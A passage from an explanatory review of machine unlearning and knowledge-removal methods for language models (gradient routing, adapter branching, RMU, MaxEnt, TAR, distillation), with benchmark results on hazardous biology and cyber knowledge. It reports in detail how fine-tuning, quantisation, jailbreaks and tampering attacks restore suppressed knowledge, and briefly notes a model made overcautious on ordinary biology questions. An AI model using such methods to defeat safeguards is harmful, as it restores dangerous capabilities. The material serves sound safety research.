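Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption directly by switching off all masking in a trained model and measuring how strongly English and Spanish stories would change each part of it. Spanish stories mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of nearly the same size from both languages, which fits less well with how little Spanish had leaked into them. They suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Roland and colleagues also treat absorption as a possible explanation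 for GRAM that nobody has confirmed.

For a developer, the important question is which labels are missing. Roland and colleagues withheld half the labels without regard to content, so the labelled half was a fair sample of the rest. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes, and if the text it misses is very different from the labelled text, the module may not absorb it. The Wikipedia and California experiments suggest that absorption can extend somewhat beyond the labelled text, but nobody has measured how far it extends for dangerous material.

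*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a related effect without masking gradients. Each source of text has its own set of "sink" neurons, drawn at random from a common pool, and all sources also use shared neurons that are always on. Every source changes the shared neurons, so text from other sources constantly disturbs what they learn from any one source. The sinks suffer less interference and learn each source's facts first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to correct.

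Researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia, treating each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Switching off an article's sinks, the parts of the model assigned to it, removed facts found only in that article and left facts that also appeared elsewhere, much as retraining without the article would. This would suit a publisher who wants one work removed, but dangerous knowledge rarely comes from a single document. A source can also be a larger group of texts. A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source, and after its sinks were switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never read them. The developer has to decide what counts as a source before training begins.

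### Branching from a filtered model

Model branching is a simpler way to make several versions. The developer trains a base model on filtered data, then trains copies of it further on the filtered-out subjects for users who can be trusted with them. The public gets the base model, which was never trained on the dangerous text.

Roland and colleagues tested two forms of branching, using the same total training computation as for GRAM. In one, each branch is a full copy of the model, and training changes all its weights. This worked about as well as GRAM, but the developer has to store and run a separate model for each subject, which is wasteful if some of the models have few users.

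In the second form, the developer freezes the base model and trains a low-rank adapter, a small addition to its weights. If *W* is a table of weights in the base model, the adapted version uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much thinner tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. In the 800-million-weight model, a typical *W* had about 10 million entries (1,600 × 6,400), and its adapter had about 1 million. The developer keeps one base model and adds whichever adapter a user is allowed to have.

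With complete labels, adapters nearly matched GRAM at 800 million weights. Both also performed similarly to filtering in the larger models. The methods differed more in the small story model. The table gives average compute ratios, where higher is better in the first two columns and lower is better in the last two.

| Story model | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after attack |
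|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Branching, full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching, adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Branching seems to remove more than filtering here, but its models were also worse at stories in general, which would make them worse at the removed topics too. They were worse partly because some of the fixed training budget went to the branches.

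GRAM had clearer advantages in two other tests. Adding all four adapters to the base model at once made it worse in every category, while GRAM's modules combined without loss. When half the labels were missing, branching with adapters did no better than filtering (both had a compute ratio of 0.85), because the base model had already learned virology from unlabelled data. These advantages seem to come from how GRAM trains the modules rather than from their structure. In a model with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues built GRAM with adapters instead of extra neurons, and it performed much the same.

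The main comparison may have favored adapters, because each sensitive subject made up only 0.25% of the data and an adapter may be too small to learn a subject from far more text. But branching is much easier to adopt. It uses training methods developers already have and lets them add a new subject after the base model is finished, whereas GRAM requires them to choose the categories before training starts. Roland and colleagues concede that GRAM would take considerable engineering effort and add complexity that leading developers may want to avoid. A developer with good labels and only a few kinds of trusted user would probably do better with branching.

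### From small experiments to real deployments

Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from measurements of loss. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to get meaningful scores on the WMDP benchmark, and nobody has shown that GRAM with its virology module turned on would be as useful to a virologist as an ordinary model.

The models were also only pretrained, and fine-tuning them to follow instructions could strengthen or erode the separation. If a developer fine-tuned the complete model on conversations about viruses, some of the module's knowledge might pass into the core. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since applied gradient routing after pretraining, in models of up to 32 billion weights, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. Nobody has published a test of GRAM on a leading company's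 largest models.

The protection a removable module gives also depends on where it is kept. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can delete the modules, leaving users with something close to a filtered model. A company that serves trusted users has to keep the modules, and a thief who copied the complete weights would get them too. The same is true of adapters, although a company could store those separately from the base model and guard them more closely.

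Entangled knowledge is harder to confine, because a core with enough biological knowledge to be useful may be able to supply part of what the deleted module contained. Cloud and colleagues argue only that gradient routing might reduce the trade-off between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge. A laboratory that receives a virology module gets the knowledge for both vaccine research and weapons research, so the developer still has to decide which laboratories to trust.

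## Can a trained model be made to forget?

A developer has to choose filtering, gradient routing or branching before training begins, but may discover a dangerous ability only when testing the finished model, or after releasing it. Retraining without the source material would be very expensive. Yuan, Pang and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) that the developer would also struggle to find all the relevant text in such a large corpus. Unlearning instead changes the finished model's weights, usually in a short fine-tuning run.

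Privacy and copyright law motivated much of the early work on unlearning in language models. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. They estimated what a model that had never read the books would write, then trained their model on those estimates. Afterwards it described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and said his two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. However, Deeb and Roger report that later researchers recovered some of the information, in some cases just by changing the format of the questions.

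In principle, an unlearned model should behave exactly like one trained without the forget text, the material the developer wants to remove. Nobody has such a model to compare with, and its behaviour might not be desirable anyway. Yuan and colleagues examined a small-scale substitute, a model that had learned some invented biographies but not others. Asked about the people it had never read about, it made up plausible false answers to 74% of the questions. Most researchers therefore settle for two simpler goals: low scores on the forget text's subject and unchanged scores on everything else. They combine these in one formula:

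total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of a forget loss and a retain loss, with the number *α* setting the balance between them. The forget loss is small when the model handles the forget text badly, and the retain loss is small when it handles other text as well as it did before. The main methods differ mostly in their forget loss.

### Raising the loss on the forget text

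Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction loss, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the text it is learning from. Gradient ascent reverses the sign:

forget loss = log *p*(forget text)

Minimizing this loss makes the forget text improbable, but log *p* has no lower limit, so the algorithm can always reduce the loss further. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the training steps can stay about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the forget text. The model soon drifts so far that it writes gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

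One test used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tuned a model on all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent worked best after six steps and then deteriorated sharply. Adding a retain loss helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model trained with both gradient ascent and a retain loss correctly said the Eiffel Tower was in Paris, then repeated the word "work" over and over.

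Negative preference optimisation limits the damage. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and treats the forget text as a rejected answer with no preferred one beside it:

forget loss = (2/*β*) × log(1 + (*p*<sub>now</sub>/*p*<sub>start</sub>)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *p*<sub>now</sub> is the probability that the model currently gives to a piece of forget text, *p*<sub>start</sub> is the probability it gave before unlearning, and *β* is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

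weight = 2*p*<sub>now</sub><sup>*β*</sup> / (*p*<sub>now</sub><sup>*β*</sup> + *p*<sub>start</sub><sup>*β*</sup>)

If *β* is 1, the weight starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. The method therefore almost stops training the model against text it no longer predicts. With a smaller *β* the weight falls more slowly, and as *β* approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent.

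When the model had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, negative preference optimisation with a retain loss was the only method that met Zhang and colleagues' standard for forgetting while largely preserving general ability. The model's answers about the forgotten authors were fluent but wrong. However, it had learned about these authors during brief fine-tuning, whereas a model would learn dangerous biology during pretraining. Later experiments showed that this difference matters.

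### Scrambling internal activations

As a model reads text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) replaces the activations for dangerous text with a meaningless signal. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as:

*L* = E‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*<sub>F</sub>) − *c***u**‖² + *α* E‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*<sub>R</sub>) − *h*<sub>old</sub>(*x*<sub>R</sub>)‖²

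- *x*<sub>F</sub> is a piece of forget text, and *x*<sub>R</sub> is a piece of text on subjects the model should keep.
- *h*<sub>new</sub> is the list of activations at one chosen layer of the model under treatment, and *h*<sub>old</sub> is the same list in an untouched copy of the original.
- **u** is a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, and *c* is a number that sets how far along it the activations should go.
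- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, E means the average over many texts, and *α* sets the balance as before.

The first term pulls the activations for all dangerous text towards the same random point, so later layers get little usable information. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were. Dang and colleagues' analysis suggests that pulling activations towards a random point lowers the model's confidence in its next words, which makes it give wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, where activations are often larger than *c* and the first term stops shrinking. Their variant adjusts *c* to the size of the activations.

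Li and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 along with the WMDP benchmark. Their first version, CUT, pushed the model in a calculated direction instead of a random one. It found this direction by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a dangerous subject from those for "You are a novice at" it. CUT changed the weights of only three layers. The table shows their results, where guessing would score 25%.

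| Accuracy | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Three older methods left the smaller model's biology score at 45% or higher and damaged its general knowledge more.

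Li and colleagues had other reasons to think the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated jailbreak that got the answers out of the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500.

This evidence was weaker than it looked. The jailbreak test used one question from each subject. Dang and colleagues' analysis suggests that RMU also makes it hard for an automated attack to find useful changes to a prompt, so the attack could fail even if the knowledge were still there. Deeb and Roger note that handwritten jailbreaks did get past RMU. They also point out that a classifier trained on activations can miss information that remains in the weights.

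### Pushing the model towards guessing

Gradient ascent makes the right answer improbable, but doesn't necessarily make the model uncertain. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of reversing the loss. Suppose a model choosing among four years for the founding of the World Health Organization gives the right year a probability of 90% and the others 4%, 3% and 3%. Gradient ascent might change these to 1% for the right year and 95%, 2% and 2% for the others, leaving the model more confident in a false answer than it had been in the right one.

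Maximum-entropy unlearning (MaxEnt) makes the model spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. Entropy measures how evenly it is spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the model's vocabulary. In the example, with base-2 logarithms, the entropy starts at 0.63 and falls to 0.36 after gradient ascent. An even split between the four years would give the maximum of 2. MaxEnt uses −*H*, averaged over the forget text, as its forget loss. Yuan and colleagues, who proposed MaxEnt for language models, argue that this target is better defined than the behaviour of a hypothetical retrained model and doesn't reward plausible false answers.

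Later versions try to disturb the model less. A vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, so the method in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* evens out only the most probable candidates. *BLADE* (2026) instead stops training on a token once the model is uncertain enough:

forget loss = max(0, *τ* log *V* − *H*)

*V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, log *V* is the highest possible entropy, and *τ* is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches that fraction of the maximum, the gradient is exactly zero, which limits changes to weights that other subjects also use.

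MaxEnt can greatly change a model's outputs on the text it targets, with little effect on other text. In one experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), before any distillation, MaxEnt raised the loss on the forget text from 3.5 to between 11.3 and 12.2, while the loss on retained text rose by about 0.01 at most. But a model can still hold the knowledge when its outputs are uncertain. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, a short fine-tuning attack reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

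### What fine-tuning brings back

Deeb and Roger's retraining test fine-tunes a model on some forgotten facts and tests it on others. They applied it to three unlearning methods, mainly using Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on false answers. They unlearned facts written as plain text but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, since a model that has really lost a fact should lack it in any format.

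All three methods failed to remove facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger considered models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on material meant to be kept. After retraining, these models' scores on the untaught facts were at least 88% of the original model's after the same retraining. This held for historical dates, groups of general exam subjects and questions from WMDP.

Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model scored only 25% on the material it was meant to keep. Retraining still recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, so the retain loss, which is meant to preserve the rest of the model, isn't the only reason the methods failed.

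The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning, which the researchers tested by teaching the model randomly generated birthdays and then trying to make it forget them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. Guessing would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so these two methods seem to have removed most of the information. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that tests like TOFU, which use facts from fine-tuning, can make an unlearning method look much more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

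To check whether their test would miss facts hidden individually, they built a model that concealed some birthdays while still reporting others. Its accuracy on the concealed birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, at least in this artificial case.

Recovery doesn't require training on the forgotten subject. Xiao and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks undid unlearning. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking. Quantisation, a routine step that stores weights with less precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, can also bring suppressed knowledge back, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*. A customer adapting an unlearned model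 to handle invoices might therefore restore its dangerous knowledge by accident.

### A sharp minimum

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why unlearning is so easy to undo. One is that the unlearning loss may be low only in a narrow region around the unlearned model's weights. A small change to the weights in almost any direction, including one caused by unrelated training, would then raise the loss and undo the unlearning. If the region were broad, the same change would make little difference.

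Fan and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 using sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training technique. At each step, the algorithm finds the small change in the weights that would raise the loss most, then trains the model to keep its loss low even after that change. When Xiao and colleagues tested this with several unlearning methods, it sometimes slightly reduced how much knowledge came back, but the model often lost some general ability as well. A sharp minimum may still be part of the explanation, because the technique protects against small changes to the weights and an attacker can make larger ones.

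### Changes to the dominant components

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. A few components accounted for most of the variation in the activations for the text to be forgotten. These components reflect patterns common to many texts, while the many smaller components carry more of what distinguishes one text from another.

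Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining mostly changed them back, often by more than 90%. Changes to the minor components lasted better. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this, which treats training as if its effects were linear:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e<sup>−*aσ*²*T*</sup>

Here *σ*² is the variation along a component, *T* is the number of retraining steps, and *a* is a constant. If retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variation. This account may also explain why training on unrelated text restores knowledge, since many kinds of text would share the same dominant components.

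Their fix, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation and the largest components before calculating the forget loss, so the loss acts mainly on the rest. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking is a forget loss that trains each block of neurons to produce output unrelated to its original output. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang proposed in 2025, removes common directions from the activations and gradients used to compute each weight update. The table gives accuracy on WMDP questions for Llama 3.1 8B. The retrained scores come from Deeb and Roger's test.

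| Accuracy | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – | 64.0% (no unlearning) | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
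| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The best combination is a large improvement on the methods of 2024. After retraining, its model had about 20% of the original model's advantage over guessing in cybersecurity and 4% in biology, compared with 91% and 64% for RMU. But CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU helped only a little without it.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after retraining. In cybersecurity, adding MCU to CIR reduced this gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that reduction comes from a higher score before retraining. The score after retraining, which matters more to a developer worried about attackers, fell by 5.6 points.

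The best evidence for their explanation comes from removing the same number of randomly chosen directions instead of the largest components. The cybersecurity score after retraining was then 37.6%, about the same as without MCU, so the choice of directions mattered. The method is also sensitive to details. When the researchers stopped treating the average activation as a separate component, the biology score after retraining rose to 35.4%, worse than with CIR alone.

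### A suppressor over intact knowledge

Li, Li and colleagues attribute the problem to which weights unlearning changes. Suppose some weights together add 5 points to a model's score for a dangerous answer. Unlearning could reduce those weights to zero, or leave them alone and turn previously inactive weights into suppressors that subtract 5 points. The model's output is the same either way, but if later training disturbs the suppressors, the answer returns. Li, Li and colleagues argue that unlearning tends to create suppressors because this is easier than removing the original knowledge.

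Their method, FDCU, tries to rule out that shortcut. It first estimates whether each weight helps to produce the dangerous output, by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the output's log-probability. A positive result means that the weight contributes. It then scales down each proposed change:

change in a weight ≈ 1/(1 + 50*f*) × 1/(1 + 20*h*) × unlearning gradient

*f* measures how important the weight is to harmless text, and *h* marks weights that don't contribute to the dangerous output. If *h* is 1, the second factor is 1/21, so the weight can change only about 5% as much as it otherwise would, and most of the change has to come from weights that do contribute.

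The next table shows their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. SSIUU, an earlier 2026 method based on the same explanation, penalises the growth of suppressors.

| WMDP accuracy | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% | 52.4% | 35.4% | 59.6% |
| SSIUU | 33.5% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 35.6% |
| CIR | 32.4% | 33.4% | 27.9% | 27.1% |
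| FDCU | 31.9% | 32.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

FDCU barely improves on CIR and borrows its forget loss from CIR, so these results can't show that blocking suppressors made FDCU robust. In a more informative experiment, Li, Li and colleagues used FDCU to make a 3-billion-weight model stop giving harmful answers, with and without the factor that blocks suppressors. Both versions at first refused about 91% of harmful prompts. After retraining, the full version still refused 88.6%, and the version without that factor refused 81.2%. This supports the explanation, but only for refusals, which may not work the same way as knowledge.

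CIR's results differ sharply between the two studies. Retraining raised its cybersecurity score by 17 points in Xiao and colleagues' experiment but slightly lowered it in Li, Li and colleagues'. The models, data and settings all differed, and Li, Li and colleagues' attack was fairly light, training only a small set of added weights for three passes over a fifth of the forget text. A method that resists one short attack may therefore do much worse against another. In both studies, the retraining used parts of the forget set, which was probably far smaller than the 300 million tokens of specialist text that O'Brien and colleagues used against filtered models.

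These explanations may be compatible. Unlearning could add a suppressor that acts mostly along the dominant components and that small changes to the weights can dislodge. Each explanation implies that the usual methods change the output by the quickest route, which leaves most of the knowledge in place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, takes a similar view of gradient ascent, describing it as training in a new direction that leaves the underlying knowledge largely intact, rather than as the original training run backwards. The survey found no method that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget text.

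### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Unlearning can remove useful knowledge even when it fails to remove dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues' 2024 method preserved college-level biology and computer science but greatly lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material that students and defenders need. They had collected harmless biology and security texts to protect this knowledge, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia articles as the retain text. Training on text too similar to the forget text seemed to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage.

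The damage can also spread much further. When Xiao and colleagues used RMU to remove biology, the model's overall MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 45.5%. With CIR added, it fell only to 63.7%, so techniques that make unlearning more durable can also make it more precise. This fits the dominant-components explanation, since changing patterns that many subjects share would damage those subjects and be easy to reverse.

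Some side effects are hard to predict. A model represents more things than it has separate directions for, so unrelated people, companies or concepts can share parts of their representations. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that removing one entity can degrade what the model knows about another with no obvious connection to it. For example, the model may still answer fluently but get a medical concept wrong. A developer who checks only the removed subject and a general exam could easily miss this.

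Li and colleagues suggested using access controls to deal with the loss of useful knowledge. A company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. This is simpler than training removable modules, but it carries the same risk of theft.

### When suppression may be enough

Some uses don't require removing knowledge from the weights. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. If a company keeps its weights private, most users can only send prompts, so they can't fine-tune the model to undo the suppression. Shankar and colleagues judge suppression sufficient against casual users in this position, but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that gets around it.

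Unlearning has a practical advantage over filtering because a company can apply it late and repeat it. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without seeing the weights, and this could restore dangerous knowledge, deliberately or by accident. Filtering can't remove what a customer has taught the model, but Li and colleagues propose repeating the unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before the company makes the resulting model available.

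It is hard to know how much protection suppression provides. Deeb and Roger warn that researchers tend to overestimate resistance to jailbreaks, because they can't try every prompt and an untested one may succeed. RMU withstood many automated attacks before people defeated it by hand. For a hosted model, unlearning is therefore best used in addition to input filters and monitoring. In an open-weight model, fine-tuning can quickly undo the methods of 2024, and there is still little evidence that newer ones would withstand a determined attacker.

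## Can removal be made to survive further training?

A little fine-tuning undoes ordinary unlearning, while data filtering takes more fine-tuning to undo. Researchers have tried to make removal more durable by exposing a model to simulated attacks during training, by copying its behaviour into a fresh network, and by counteracting dangerous knowledge throughout pretraining.

### The price of recovery

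The realistic aim is to make recovering a removed subject require about as much data and computation as teaching it to a model that never learned it. Suppose a model that never learned virology needs 2 million tokens of virology papers to reach a certain score. If an unlearned model needs only 20,000, nearly all the knowledge was still in its weights. If it needs 2 million, the method removed about as much as perfect data filtering would have. It could need more if the method left the weights in a state that makes virology unusually hard to learn.

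The compute needed to restore removed knowledge can't rise without limit, because fine-tuning and pretraining are the same process. In the worst case, an attacker can replace every weight with a random number and train a new model on text that includes the missing subject, which would erase any safeguard in the old weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes an attacker with far less compute than pretraining requires, since anyone with more could train their own model without safeguards.

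*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the practical limit on the cost of breaking a safeguard is probably much lower than the cost of pretraining, because an attacker needs only the text relevant to the attack. It estimates that the 10,000-step attack O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models cost about $200. It also calculates that, for a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to break in three years, breaking it today would have to cost about $27,000 ($10,000 × 1.4³) if computing power per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year and nothing else changes. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed threefold each year, that figure rises to about $740,000 ($10,000 × 4.2³).

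The second figure may be too pessimistic about fine-tuning, since a better recipe for training new models doesn't necessarily make an old one cheaper to fine-tune. But it does make a replacement model cheaper to train, which lowers the limit on what any safeguard can achieve.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), makes attacks part of the model's training. It starts with an unlearning step similar to RMU. It then repeats a cycle 750 times:

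1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy handles dangerous text.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the attacked copy would do worse, while keeping the original's behaviour on other text much the same.

In symbols, TAR minimises

total loss = *λ*<sub>1</sub> × E[*L*<sub>resist</sub>(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*<sub>2</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*)

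Here *θ* is the model's weights, and attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack. *L*<sub>resist</sub> is small when a model handles dangerous text badly, E is the average over different attacks, and the two *λ*s set the balance. Ordinary unlearning would calculate the first loss for *θ* itself, ignoring what happens after release.

Calculating exactly how a change in *θ* affects the attacked copy would require tracing it through all 64 steps. TAR approximates this by calculating the gradient for the copy's weights and applying it to the original's. Resistance also depends on the choice of *L*<sub>resist</sub>. When Tamirisa and colleagues used a loss that favoured high prediction error, the model learned to make the error jump in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. A loss that favoured uncertain predictions eventually held the attacker back for all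 64 steps.

TAR appeared to withstand further training much better than RMU. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the starting model, scored 70.5% on WMDP's biology questions. RMU cut this to 31.2%, but the score averaged 64.9% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, typically of 500 steps. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them. In chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR's average after the attacks was within four percentage points of random guessing. However, TAR also lowered the model's scores on MMLU questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

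Latent adversarial training simulates an attacker who looks for changes to the model's activations, rather than its weights, that bring out the unwanted behaviour. The developer trains the model to behave well despite those changes. Circuit breaking, which simulates no attacker, trains the model until its activations for harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, so later layers no longer receive the signal they relied on.

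### What happened in independent tests

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the same model, using five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. The table shows each method's score on WMDP biology before the attacks and after the most successful attack of each kind. The last two columns show general knowledge and the quality of long answers before any attack.

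| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | Long answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking did little damage to the model and held up very well against prompt attacks, which makes it attractive for a company that keeps its weights private. But tampering brought back nearly everything it had removed. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't help in this test. Only TAR withstood tampering, but its model's writing was often not fluent, which makes the model less useful to everyone, including attackers.

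TAR did worse when researchers aimed their attacks at it specifically. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's published biology model, several times each. The results varied widely between runs, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported averages over many attacks, but an attacker can try several times and keep the best result.

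Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless biology largely restored the dangerous knowledge, so TAR must have left it in the weights. An earlier version of the model scored about 25%, but this rose to more than 45% without any fine-tuning when the researchers changed the prompt format and read the model's full answers. The later version fixed this but became too cautious about ordinary biology questions. It also did noticeably worse on a wider range of tasks and answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

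The most recent large comparison is about refusals, so it bears only indirectly on missing knowledge. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, tuning each attack to each model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model's worst result was above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is the most harmful, including models defended with circuit breaking, latent adversarial training or TAR. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's score on the general knowledge test from 45% to about 18%. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format.

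According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of fine-tuning, but the best defence in independent tests withstood several hundred steps. One likely reason is that each method trains the model against a narrow set of attacks, and an attacker can use a different one. Casper and colleagues suggest training against more varied attacks, but also say that methods applied after pretraining may not be able to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply.

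### Copying behaviour into a new network

Distillation avoids the problem of knowledge left in old weights by starting again with new ones. A student model learns to give the same probabilities for the next token as a teacher model. The usual measure of the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*v*) log(*p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>student</sub>(*v*))

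The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *D* is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If the teacher has been unlearned, its predictions on dangerous text are useless. The student copies only those predictions, so it should not acquire knowledge that the teacher retains but doesn't reveal in them.

Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first tested whether models that behave identically also have the same knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the same predictions.

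All three models now showed equally little knowledge of Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds. The same happened with a model that had learned multiplication and division. This is a serious problem for any unlearning method that works by adjusting a model's outputs, because the knowledge remained even when the outputs were perfect.

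In practice a developer has no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues copied one that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The fresh students relearned the missing subject much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. How well a student resisted relearning depended on its teacher. In arithmetic, the teacher treated with MaxEnt kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and fell to 1.3% on multiplication and division. The teacher treated with RMU had 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less.

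The method needs far fewer labels than filtering does. Lee and colleagues estimate that the unlearning step needs labelled text equal to 0.01% of the pretraining data. The students then trained on unlabelled text that still included Korean, which did not need to be filtered out because the teacher's poor predictions limited how much of it the students learned.

#### A partly randomised student

Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

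*θ*<sub>student</sub> = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>teacher</sub> + *αβN*

where *N* is random noise, *β* sets its size, and *α* sets how much of the old model to discard. If *α* is 0.6, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise goes in. The student then copies the undamaged teacher until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept, or has gone through the training data once.

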